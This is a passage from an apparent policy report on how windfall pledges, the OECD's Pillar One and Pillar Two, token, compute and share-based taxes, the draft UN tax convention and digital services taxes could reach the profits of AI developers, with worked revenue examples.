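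It is hard to say whether Google kept its word, because it promised in its letter to give 1% of its profits "in some form." In 2017, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pledged $1 billion in grants over five years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $241 billion after tax from 2018 to 2022, and 1% of that is $2.4 billion. The grants alone would fall short, but Google also gives charities free advertising worth large sums, and the letter did not rule out counting it. A windfall agreement should therefore specify whether a firm can pay with its own products and how to value them.

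A transfer of shares would have been much easier to check. At the 2004 offer price, 1% of Google was worth about $230 million. Ignoring any change in the number of shares, an independent foundation that received and kept that stake would have held roughly $20 billion by 2024, when Alphabet was worth $2 trillion.

### Which terms lasted

OpenAI's cap failed because the nonprofit's own directors approved a change of terms, which is the risk described in the previous section. No court found a breach. Two attorneys general did not save the cap, but the nonprofit kept control and secured a large shareholding, largely because it was a charity and they could demand fair treatment for it. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that attorneys general have little incentive to police charities. They were probably right about most charities, but one with assets of $130 billion attracts more attention. This is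 a reason to make the distributor a charity in a state with a capable attorney general, even if the contract also appoints a private plaintiff.

Control over a company's mission without a financial stake has proved fragile elsewhere too. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and boycotts of Unilever followed. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales, and later spun off all its ice-cream brands. Fortune (2026) compares the Ben & Jerry's board with the bodies that oversee OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions. Anthropic's trust has stronger rights, since it can replace most of Anthropic's board, but it has not yet had to use them against the founders in a public dispute.

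Issued shares have the best record so far, but the OpenAI Foundation has held its shares for just over a year, and Anthropic's fund has existed for less than two months. Neither company has earned anything near a windfall, so nobody yet knows whether a board would leave such a stake intact once it was worth trillions. All three developers are American, and two were founded with unusual public missions. A firm without such a mission might never make these promises, or might drop them sooner.

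## How a multilateral tax would reach AI profits

A tax depends on which countries have the right to tax a firm, not on the firm's willingness to keep a promise. Most proposals for taxing AI either build on the Inclusive Framework's two plans, Pillar One and Pillar Two, or try to bypass them.

### Why market countries collect so little

Suppose an American developer sells $3 billion of AI subscriptions a year in Poland but has no office there. Poland can charge value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that customers pay, but it generally can't charge the developer corporate tax.

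Even if the developer opened an office in Poland, it could limit the profit taxed there by choosing which of its companies owns the AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how multinationals transfer digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The developer could sell its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax rate, and have its Polish company pay that subsidiary $2.9 billion a year for the right to offer the service. Poland could then tax only what was left of the other $100 million in revenue after local costs. Tax authorities can insist on the price that unrelated companies would have agreed, but comparable sales of frontier models are hard to find.

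Some of the most extreme tax arrangements have ended, including the "Double Irish", which Apple once used to pay almost no tax on billions of dollars of profit. Windfall Trust puts the worldwide tax rates of Apple and Google at about 15.6% today, still well below the average statutory rate.

### Pillar One's formula

The part of Pillar One that would change this is called Amount A. According to the OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), it covers multinationals with revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10% of revenue, apart from some industries such as mining and regulated finance. Market countries may tax a quarter of the residual profit, which is the profit above 10% of revenue, and they divide it according to their share of the firm's sales. If a firm has revenue R and profit P, a country with a share s of its sales may tax

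s × 0.25 × (P − 0.10R).

Suppose a firm has revenue of $500 billion and profit of $200 billion. Ten per cent of its revenue is $50 billion, so its residual profit is $150 billion, and a quarter of that is $37.5 billion. A country with 3% of the firm's sales may tax $1.125 billion of that quarter. At a 25% tax rate, it would collect $281 million.

A country qualifies once the firm's sales there reach €1 million, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion, even if the firm has no office there. Sales are counted in the country where the customer uses the product, and advertising sales where people see the ads. A firm that can't trace some of its final customers may assign up to 5% of the reallocated profit to poorer countries in proportion to their GDP.

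These rules suit AI subscriptions better than chips. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns $310 billion a year in operating profit on revenue of $463 billion, so market countries could tax about $66 billion of its profit. But the OECD assigns sales of finished goods to the place where the final customer takes delivery. A server in an American data centre would probably count as an American sale even if all its users were in Kenya. If most AI rents stayed with chipmakers, Pillar One would benefit countries with data centres more than countries with many AI users.

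OpenAI and Anthropic have enough revenue to qualify but no profit to reallocate. Once a developer became profitable, it could first deduct earlier losses, so market countries might have to wait longer to tax its profits. If the firm in the example had $100 billion of losses left to deduct, its residual profit would fall to $50 billion and the reallocated amount to $12.5 billion. A group with a low overall margin can still fall under the rules if a division that it reports separately passes both tests. For example, the rules could cover an online retailer's very profitable cloud business even if grocery sales lowered the group's overall margin.

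If market countries tax the $37.5 billion, other countries have to stop taxing it, or the firm would pay tax on it twice. The order in which they give this relief depends on the ratio of the firm's profit in each country to its payroll and depreciation there. A subsidiary that reported $60 billion of profit with 200 employees would have an extremely high ratio, so its country would give relief first, until its ratio fell to the next highest.

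A market country also gets less if it already taxes some of the firm's unusually high profit. Suppose the country with 3% of sales already taxes $1 billion of such profit at a local subsidiary. In most cases, its allocation would fall by 35% of that $1 billion, from $1.125 billion to $775 million. If the subsidiary did little besides marketing and distribution, the allocation would fall by 90% of the $1 billion, to $225 million.

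One company in the group would file a single return, usually with the home country's tax authority, and pay each market country directly. This would spare small tax authorities a lot of work. But the scheme needs a treaty that overrides existing ones, and it can take effect only after 30 states ratify it, including the home countries of at least 60% of the covered firms. Countries that join would also have to give up digital services taxes, which some now charge on the sales of large technology companies.

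### Why Pillar One raises little new revenue

Pillar One mostly changes which countries may tax a profit, not how much tax the firm pays. OECD (2023) estimates that in 2021 Pillar One would have reallocated $204.6 billion of profit from 106 firms, but raised total tax revenue by only $17.4 billion to $31.7 billion. That is 8.5 to 15.5 cents of added revenue for each dollar reallocated.

The revenue gain comes from differences in tax rates. If the $37.5 billion in the example moved from a country that taxed it at 5% to countries that taxed it at 25%, total revenue would rise by $7.5 billion. If it moved from the United States, where the federal rate is 21%, the gain would be $1.5 billion. The OECD expects about 70% of the reallocated profit to come from "investment hubs", places where the stock of foreign investment exceeds 150% of GDP. Low-income countries would gain the most relative to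 the corporate tax they already collect.

A country can gain tax revenue from firms that sell there but lose revenue from firms that report their profits there. *Tax Revenue from Pillar One Amount A* (Barake and Le Pouhaër, 2023) therefore subtracts the cost of tax relief from its simulated revenue for each country. Tax Foundation, an American research group, calls the plan "a limited redistribution". That seems right, although $281 million a year from a single firm would matter a great deal to a small country.

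### Pillar Two's minimum rate

Pillar Two applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. As the OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains, a group calculates the tax rate it pays in each country where it operates. Where that rate is below 15%, it owes

top-up tax = (15% − rate paid) × (profit − exclusion).

The exclusion is a percentage of the group's payroll and physical assets in the country, so the tax falls mainly on profit from patents, software and other things that are easy to move.

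Suppose a French developer reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, where it has almost no staff or buildings. The shortfall from the 15% minimum is 10% of the profit, or $1 billion. The low-tax country can collect this first if it has passed its own top-up tax. Otherwise, France can charge the parent company. If France has no rule allowing this, countries that do can charge companies based there that are further down the chain of ownership. As a last resort, other countries where the developer operates divide the bill according to its employees and physical assets in each.

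Owning data centres in the low-tax country would reduce the charge. If the developer had $40 billion of them there and the exclusion was 5% of their value, it would exclude $2 billion of profit and owe $800 million. Tax breaks that only let a firm deduct the cost of such investments sooner don't usually trigger a top-up.

Where the customers are doesn't affect which country gets this money. A country where millions of people use the developer's AI gets nothing, even at the last stage, if the developer has no staff or equipment there. The low-tax country that attracted the profit can keep the whole $1 billion. Pillar Two does make profit shifting less worthwhile, which helps countries where firms do real work.

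The OECD's Pillar Two minimum tax needs no treaty. Countries may choose whether to adopt its rules, but those that do must write them into domestic law consistently. Wolters Kluwer's *OECD BEPS Pillar 2* (2026) explains that groups with US headquarters are now exempt from the parent-country and last-resort charges, but not from a low-tax country's own top-up tax.

### Building a progressive tax on the two pillars

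The table compares the two pillars with the main proposals for taxing AI.

| Tax | Who collects it | Who receives the money | Whether it needs a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | Market countries, through a single return | Market countries, by share of sales | Yes |
| Pillar Two | Low-tax country, then home country, then others | The country that collects it | No, but national laws must fit together |
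| Progressive global corporate tax | As under the two pillars | Market countries gain from the first pillar, mainly low-tax and home countries from the second | Yes, for the first pillar |
| Excess-profit tax | Countries where the firm reports profit | The country that collects it | Only to give market countries a share |
| Tax on AI use | Customer's country | Customer's country | No |
| Tax on computing power | Country with the data centres | Country with the data centres | No, but data centres can move |
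| Tax payable in shares | Usually the home country | A public fund in that country | No |

Windfall Trust proposes a progressive global corporate tax, under which the most profitable multinationals would pay higher rates. Governments would jointly set the rates for these firms, and each country would set its own rates for other companies. Over time, the share of residual profit that market countries may tax would rise from 25% to 30%, 40% or even 50%. The minimum rate for the largest firms would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%.

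Market countries need a larger share of residual profit much more than they need a higher minimum rate. If they could tax half of the residual profit, they could tax $75 billion of the example firm's profit, and the country with 3% of sales could tax $2.25 billion of that profit. A higher minimum rate would raise more money overall. If the firm paid 15.6% on its $200 billion profit, a 25% minimum would cost it up to $18.8 billion more. But under Pillar Two's charging order, most of that money would go to the countries where the firm reported its profit or had its headquarters.

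Windfall Trust cites an OECD estimate that the 15% minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year. It suggests that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion, since most countries now tax multinationals at effective rates between 15% and 25%. It calls this a ballpark figure, and the true amount would depend on how firms and governments responded. Both estimates cover every industry. A higher rate would raise very little from the leading independent AI developers as long as they are losing money.

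### Splitting up, double taxation and the burden on workers

A tax rate that rises with a firm's profit gives the firm a reason to split up, as the sample windfall function does. The firm in the example could escape a top rate on profits above $100 billion by dividing into four companies that each earn $50 billion. Governments can count subsidiaries together, as both pillars do, but this wouldn't cover a split in which shareholders receive shares in four independent companies.

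A rate based on the profit margin, as in Pillar One's existing formula, would be harder to avoid in this way. If the original firm split into four companies, each with revenue of $125 billion and profit of $50 billion, their total residual profit would still be $150 billion. The firm would have to split into more than 20 companies to bring each below the revenue threshold.

The formula instead favours mergers with less profitable businesses. If the firm bought a retailer with revenue of $700 billion and profit of $21 billion, their combined residual profit would be only $101 billion. The group as a whole would pass the profit test, so the rule for separate divisions wouldn't apply. At present, a firm is unlikely to buy a retailer for this reason, because Pillar One has little effect on its total tax bill. A much higher rate on residual profit would strengthen the incentive to merge.

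Critics also object to double taxation, which may mean either of two things. One is that two countries tax the same profit, a problem that relief like Pillar One's can solve. The other is that a company pays tax on its profit and its shareholders then pay tax on their dividends. A corporate rate of 21.2% and a dividend tax of 20% together take 37% of the profit, slightly more than tax takes from the cost of employing an average worker. But shareholders can often defer the second tax, so double taxation is a better argument against high rates on firms that pay out their profits than on firms whose owners can wait indefinitely for dividends.

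Larks's objection that taxes on capital lower wages is more serious. Korinek and Lockwood accept it for taxes on normal returns, but point out that in an economy dominated by AI, capital would no longer raise most people's wages. If a new data centre replaces workers instead of making them more productive, a tax that prevents it from being built won't lower their pay, though it may still make goods more expensive.

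Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption while people still buy most of what the economy produces. In their model, a constant sales tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and existing wealth. A 25% sales tax therefore takes 20% of both, without discouraging saving. Such a tax is an attractive way for a developer's home country to replace lost taxes on labour. It does much less for a country with few AI shareholders, because that country would collect the tax mostly from its own residents. A shareholder in San Francisco who spends her dividends there pays none of this tax to Kenya, even if some of the profit came from Kenyan customers.

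### Taxes on excess profit

An excess-profit tax would charge a high rate on economic rent and exempt normal returns. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that a tax on windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI. A company's home country could levy such a tax without a treaty, but it would keep the revenue.

The simplest version would apply a special rate to Pillar One's residual profit, which is profit above 10% of revenue. However, 10% of revenue is a poor measure of a normal return for firms with expensive data centres. Suppose the firm in the example has invested $1 trillion and its investors require a 10% return, or $100 billion a year. A 50% tax on its residual profit would take $75 billion and leave $125 billion, which is more than they require. But a rival with the same revenue and investment and a profit of $110 billion would owe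 $30 billion and keep only $80 billion, which is less than its investors could earn elsewhere.

A cash-flow tax avoids this by letting companies deduct investment immediately, as described earlier, but not interest on loans. To leave risky investments unaffected, it must also treat losses and gains alike. In the earlier example, investors build four $10 billion data centres, and only one succeeds, earning $4 billion a year. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government refunds half of the $40 billion cost and takes half of the income. Investors therefore spend $20 billion and receive $2 billion a year, the same 10% return as without the tax.

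If the government refunds only the successful centre, investors spend $35 billion to get $2 billion a year, a return of 5.7%, and the project no longer makes sense. A company like Google could still get the full benefit by deducting the failures from its other profits, but a developer with no profits could not. Without refunds for failures, the tax might strengthen the largest companies at the expense of their rivals.

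Refunds would be hard to defend politically, because at a 50% rate a loss like OpenAI's in the third quarter could entitle a company to almost $7 billion. Governments could instead let firms carry losses forward with interest, which works if a firm eventually makes enough profit to use its losses.

Even a tax that can't separate rent from normal returns may be worth having. Korinek and Lockwood consider a government that must tax both at the same rate and can't raise consumption taxes any further. Rent raises the best single rate, because taxing it does no damage. The best rate is higher still if rent is a large part of income and a few people own most of it.

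### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a developer that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the country where it billed that customer. The cloud company that ran the model would check the number of tokens and report what the developer owed. Small AI companies would be exempt.

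This tax solves the problem of location without a treaty, because it applies wherever the developer keeps its patents and whether or not it reports a profit. But it is a tax on sales, so customers may end up paying it. In a very competitive market, sellers would pass nearly all of the tax on in prices. In the textbook case of a monopolist with constant costs and a straight demand curve, a fixed tax on each unit raises the price by half of the tax. The tax would therefore capture only part of a windfall, and a loss-making developer would owe as much as a profitable one with the same sales.

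Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI, and they suggest charging the tax only once AI produces extraordinary growth or profits. Supporters who also want to slow AI down face another difficulty, according to the Tax Policy Center, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI won't raise much money.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, as would Korinek and Lockwood. If an insurer paid the tax on the AI that handled its claims, it would have a reason to use a less efficient method, and customers would pay part of the tax again in their premiums. But exempting businesses leaves a small tax base. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of it. Even if consumers provided the other 20%, a 10% tax would raise only about $2 billion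 a year worldwide. An ordinary VAT would still tax much of the value that businesses get from AI, because it applies to their final products.

Counting tokens is also difficult. A developer could under-report them, secretly substitute a cheaper model or use reasoning that the auditor can't see. Irwin and colleagues would first try to check the count from outside, then charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway does with some oil taxes, and finally demand access to the model. Only the last method would work today. A government could charge a percentage of the bill under its existing VAT for a subscription with a clear price. Token counts become useful when a company bundles AI with other products or gives it away.

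The same sentence can use more tokens in one language than in another, so with a fixed charge per token, speakers of some languages would pay more tax for the same answer. Irwin and colleagues would set separate standard amounts for different languages.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because a company that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and technical checks on how companies use them, but these would take years to develop. Until then, a high token tax would encourage large users to run their own models instead of buying from developers that pay the tax. The business exemption removes much of this incentive, since most organisations able to run their own models would owe nothing anyway.

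### Taxes on computing power

A compute tax would charge for the computing used to train and run AI. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a growing number of economists and investors take the idea seriously. The tax may be easier to enforce than a token tax, because data centres are large and cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses.

A tax on computation would do little for market countries, however, because the country with the data centre would collect it. A high rate would give firms a reason to build their next data centre elsewhere. The tax would also be a poor measure of AI's value. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation. The AI would be just as useful and replace just as much work, but the tax would fall by half.

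Korinek and Lockwood treat computing power as capital, so they would avoid taxing it while people remain the main consumers and other taxes still work. They have no such objection to taxing chipmakers' rents. Given Nvidia's present profits, this may be the more useful tax, but it would mostly benefit the United States.

The case for taxing AI capital is much stronger in a more distant scenario, in which AI systems control most of the economy's capital and use its output to expand instead of selling it to people. Governments could then raise little by taxing wages or purchases. In their simplest model, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

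### Taxes payable in shares

A government could also require AI companies to pay a tax in shares. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax like this on companies that develop generative AI. The Sanders bill described earlier would impose one at a rate of 50%. The company would issue new shares to a public fund, so it would keep all its cash and the existing owners would bear the cost. A company with 100 shares would issue about 5.3 more to give the public 5%, or another 100 to give it 50%.

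A government that collects tax in shares can tax a company before it has any profit. The public also gets part of the value of the company's worldwide business, wherever the company reports its income. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the tax could reach tax-exempt organisations too. A 50% tax on OpenAI would then cut the OpenAI Foundation's holding from 26% to 13%, moving shares from a charity that is supposed to benefit humanity to a fund for Americans.

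Governments have collected taxes in goods instead of money before. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz still expect owners to bring the takings claim described earlier. Owners might also call the charge a "direct tax", which the US Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

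The main economic objection is that investors may not believe the government will impose the tax only once. A surprise tax on existing shares doesn't change investments that companies have already made. But if investors see a one-in-five chance of another 50% tax, they can expect to lose, on average, a tenth of whatever they invest next. Korinek and Lockwood consider one-time taxes on capital impractical for this reason, and prefer that governments acquire stakes in other ways, such as through sovereign wealth funds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the returns from AI are probably large enough to keep investors interested, which is more convincing for a 5% tax than for a 50% one.

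A home country can use its company law to make a developer issue the shares. A market country would find this much harder, since its main threat against a foreign developer would be exclusion from the local market. If several countries wanted a stake in the same developer, they would have to agree on how many shares each would get, or together they might demand more than the developer's owners could give. A common fund could hold one stake for all of them, but setting it up would probably take a treaty.

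## Whether states can agree on such a tax and collect it

To raise money from a new tax on multinationals, governments have to agree on an outline, write it into legal text, pass it into law and collect the tax. In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on the outline of both pillars, according to the Tax Foundation. The table shows how far each pillar had got by early December 2026, and includes a newer plan that governments are negotiating at the United Nations (UN).

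| Step | Pillar One | Pillar Two | UN protocol on services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the aim | October 2021 | October 2021 | December 2024 |
| Legal text | Draft treaty, October 2023 | Model rules, December 2021 | First draft, July 2026 |
| In force | Nowhere | In dozens of countries, mostly since 2024 | Nowhere |
| Money | None | First returns due in mid-2026 | None |

### Why Pillar One stalled

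Pillar One's 60% ratification threshold gives the United States a veto. An annex divides 1,000 points among countries according to how many of the covered firms are headquartered in each. The treaty needs 600 points to enter into force, and the United States holds 486, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*. All other countries together hold only 514.

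Ratifying a treaty in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, according to Reuters' *OECD publishes treaty that would replace national digital taxes*. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

The treaty never reached the Senate. Governments missed a June 2024 deadline for finishing it, partly because they disagreed over Amount B, a companion plan to set standard profit margins for routine marketing and distribution. International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reports that only one member objected to the treaty itself, citing concerns about Amount B. The Inclusive Framework works by consensus, so a single objection can delay an agreement.

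Then the US government changed its position. In early 2025, the new administration condemned the "Global Tax Deal" and ordered an investigation into foreign taxes that it considered discriminatory (Tax Policy Center, *A Primer on Digital Service Taxes and the OECD's Two Pillars*, 2025). In March 2026, Rebecca Burch, a senior US Treasury official, told a European audience that Pillar One was not the framework for resuming talks on the digital economy, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

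Five years after governments agreed on how to divide the tax, talks have resumed with a much more modest aim. In May 2026, the G7 group of large rich economies said it expected a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026)). At the end of October, the OECD said its members had asked it for a plan for further work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

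Lowering the threshold to 50% would let other countries bring the treaty into force without the United States, since they have 514 points, but it would bind only the states that join. Many countries have older tax treaties with the United States that forbid them to tax the profits of an American firm with no local office, and those would still apply. The US would also have no duty to give the firm relief for tax it paid elsewhere.

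### How a threatened tax led to the side-by-side arrangement

Pillar Two was harder for the United States to block because countries could adopt it in their own laws, as the European Union did in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2023. Its designers also built in pressure on countries that stayed out. Under its last-resort charge, the Undertaxed Profits Rule, other countries could tax an American group whose profits were lightly taxed anywhere, even in the United States. EU members, Australia, South Korea and the UK have adopted this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes*.

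House Republicans responded in May 2025 by passing a budget bill that included what critics called the "revenge tax". It would have raised US tax rates on companies and investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes" by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the ordinary rate. The bill counted both the Undertaxed Profits Rule and digital services taxes as unfair.

The other G7 countries conceded within weeks. On 28 June 2025, the group announced an understanding that American companies would be exempt from Pillar Two's cross-border charges, and Congress dropped the revenge tax from the bill. The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026) lists the threat of this tax among the pressures that pushed negotiators towards a two-track system. In January 2026, all 147 members of the Inclusive Framework adopted this system as the side-by-side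 arrangement. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026).

The arrangement exempts groups with US headquarters from the Undertaxed Profits Rule and from the charge on parent companies (the Income Inclusion Rule). They still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself charges. Milin and Georges note in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that dozens of countries, including many historical tax havens, now have such a tax.

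To keep the exemption, the United States has to hold its corporate tax rate at 20% or above and maintain meaningful minimum taxes on both domestic and foreign profits. Members will review the arrangement by 2029. Other countries can ask for the same treatment in 2027 and 2028, but for now only the United States qualifies.

### What the exemption means for American AI developers

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it is weaker than Pillar Two. It applies to a company's total foreign profit, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. According to Milin and Georges, the US rate is 12.6% to 14%, compared with Pillar Two's 15% in every country.

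Suppose an American developer reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, and another $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 25%. It pays $3 billion on $20 billion, or 15%, so it owes nothing more under the American tax. Under Pillar Two, it would owe another $1 billion on the profit in the first country. Nobody collects that $1 billion unless the first country has its own top-up tax.

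Low-tax countries therefore have less reason to keep these taxes. Before the exemption, a country that failed to collect the $1 billion would have lost it to another government. That still applies to French or Japanese groups, which is probably enough to keep most of the taxes in place. But a country could keep the tax and return the money through subsidies. The January package also permits more generous tax incentives for research and production. The OECD planned to start checking countries' minimum-tax laws in the second half of 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026).

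The exemption is a bigger problem for proposals to raise the minimum rate, such as Windfall Trust's 25%. If governments adopted that rate, a country that taxed an American developer at 15% could keep doing so, and no other country could use Pillar Two to collect the remaining 10 percentage points. Unless the United States changed its law, the higher rate would mostly affect firms based elsewhere. Chinese developers have no exemption today, though China could apply for one.

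For now, the exemption matters mainly to profitable groups such as Google and Nvidia, not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

It is too early to know how much Pillar Two raises. Companies' first returns fell due in mid-2026, and tax authorities planned the first exchange of this information for December. The totals people quote are estimates of what the tax might raise. One of them, Tax Foundation's $220 billion a year, predates the exemption.

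### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries turned to the UN because they felt that rich countries dominated the OECD talks. In December 2024, the General Assembly approved the mandate for a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. China and most developing countries voted in favour, most EU members abstained, and the United States, the UK and Japan voted against.

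*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the convention as an umbrella framework with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The negotiating committee has three years and nine sessions to produce the texts. Its sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. After three more sessions, the committee will submit its work to the General Assembly in September 2027.

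All UN members may take part in the talks, but the United States walked out at the start, in February 2025. The EU countries, the UK and Japan have stayed despite their doubts. The committee can vote if it fails to reach consensus, which gives developing countries more influence than they have in the Inclusive Framework. But a majority that adopts a text cannot make the minority ratify it.

States still disagree about even the basic obligations. On the fourth day of the Nairobi talks, Zambia proposed on behalf of the African countries that states should have to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, not just "explore" them as the draft asks. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention*, a running record of the talks. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* finds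 that the latest draft, published on 16 November, leaves several of the most important questions open. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 campaign groups and trade unions objected to an earlier draft, partly because it did not ensure fair taxation of multinationals.

### Whether the UN draft could reach AI services

The draft protocol on services, published on 20 July 2026, would let a country tax services sold from abroad even if the seller had no office there. ICTD's *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross-border services* explains that the protocol has a special category for automated digital services, which a country could tax if the users were there. An AI subscription fits this category well. If a tax authority disagreed, the payment would probably fall under the general category, which covers fees for almost any service.

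A country could tax the full payment at a rate up to a maximum that the draft leaves blank. The seller could instead choose to pay the ordinary corporate rate on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit, based partly on its share of sales in that country.

The table applies these rules to the example from the previous section, a developer with revenue of $500 billion and profit of $200 billion. A market country accounts for 3% of the developer's sales, or $15 billion, and taxes profit at 25%. The 5% rate on sales and the allocation of profit in direct proportion to sales are assumptions. The last column shows what the country would collect if the developer had the same revenue but made a loss.

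| Tax | Developer with $200 billion profit | Developer making a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | $281 million | $0 |
| Digital services tax of 3% | $450 million | $450 million |
| UN draft, 5% of sales | $750 million | $750 million |
| UN draft, share of profit | $1.5 billion | $0 |

Under the UN draft, a tax on sales at any rate above about 1.9% would bring this country more than Pillar One would. But the developer may choose between the last two rows, so the country would collect $750 million from a profitable developer and nothing from one making a loss. If the developer's profit doubled while its sales stayed the same, the country would still collect only $750 million. The draft would therefore give market countries a steady income from AI but little of any windfall.

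Much also depends on what "reasonable allocation" means. The fixed formula in the UN's existing model treaty, which multiplies 30% of local sales by the firm's profit margin, would produce $450 million here instead of $1.5 billion. ICTD warns that firms could abuse the draft's version in two ways. A group could leave very little profit in the company that sells the service, because the draft doesn't count the whole group's profit. A firm could also place a few employees in the country, and might then owe tax only on the income attributable to them.

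NFTC (2026), an American trade association whose members have combined revenue of over $6 trillion, objects to the whole approach. It argues that taxing sales ignores costs. A developer with a 5% margin would lose its entire profit to a 5% tax. The option to pay on profit addresses much of this objection, if negotiators define it clearly. NFTC also warns that an American firm could pay twice, because the United States gives credit only for foreign income taxes.

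It also cites an Oxford Economics study which found that a similar tax would cost developing countries as much in lost trade, investment and growth as it raised. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned that study, and nobody can reliably estimate the effects of the UN draft before negotiators fill in the rates. But the concern that sellers will pass the tax on to local customers is serious, as it is for taxes on AI use.

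The biggest obstacle to taxing American developers this way is that the United States has left the talks. Bilateral treaties cover more than 80% of cross-border trade in services, according to ICTD, and negotiators have not decided whether the protocol would override them. Some governments want to require countries to renegotiate old treaties to match the convention (Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). Liechtenstein would rather let each country choose which of its treaties the protocol changes, according to a United Nations transcript. Neither proposal would change a treaty with the United States without its consent.

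Countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have no income tax treaty with the United States, so they can already tax American services. Existing treaties cover only 11% of low-income countries' service imports. The protocol would not require the United States to credit those taxes.

The protocol could still reach American developers through their subsidiaries. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish companies. If Ireland and Poland both joined and let the protocol override their existing treaty, Poland could tax what those companies sold there. But Ireland would have little reason to agree, because it exports a lot of services. The developers could also start selling to Poland directly from the United States.

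### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Some market countries have stopped waiting for a treaty and introduced digital services taxes, which take a small percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. More than a dozen countries have one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Because these taxes fall on revenue, governments generally treat them as outside their income tax treaties.

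These taxes bring in money. The UK's 2% tax raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than forecast, according to the National Audit Office. Receipts grew to about £800 million by the 2024-25 tax year, but that is only about 0.1% of all UK tax. France's 3% tax raises roughly €700 million a year.

Most existing taxes would not cover AI subscriptions, however. The UK's covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine. Parliament could extend the tax to all AI services, but this would not raise much yet. If 4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue of $108 billion came from the UK, a 2% tax would raise $86 million.

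The main drawback of the tax is the risk of American retaliation. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The US has since used trade deals to restrict such taxes. In October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, according to EY (2025).

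On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that went ahead with a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, but it refused to back down, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026).

Trump may not be able to carry out the threat as quickly as he suggested. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. He replaced them with a 10% global tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. The administration could also use Section 301 of the Trade Act, which permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices but requires an investigation first. The Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Act* lists Section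 301 among the options for acting against digital services taxes.

Even an unlikely tariff can deter a government. Suppose the market country in the table could raise $450 million a year from the developer, and a tariff would cost its economy $10 billion a year. If the chance of the tariff were above 4.5%, the expected loss would exceed the revenue from the tax. A large bloc such as the EU is in a stronger position because it can threaten tariffs of its own.

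### Few taxpayers, one home country

A tax with few taxpayers is much easier to collect. In its first year, 18 groups paid the UK's digital services tax, and five of them paid about 90% of it. A small team of specialists can audit five companies, even in a country that couldn't audit thousands.

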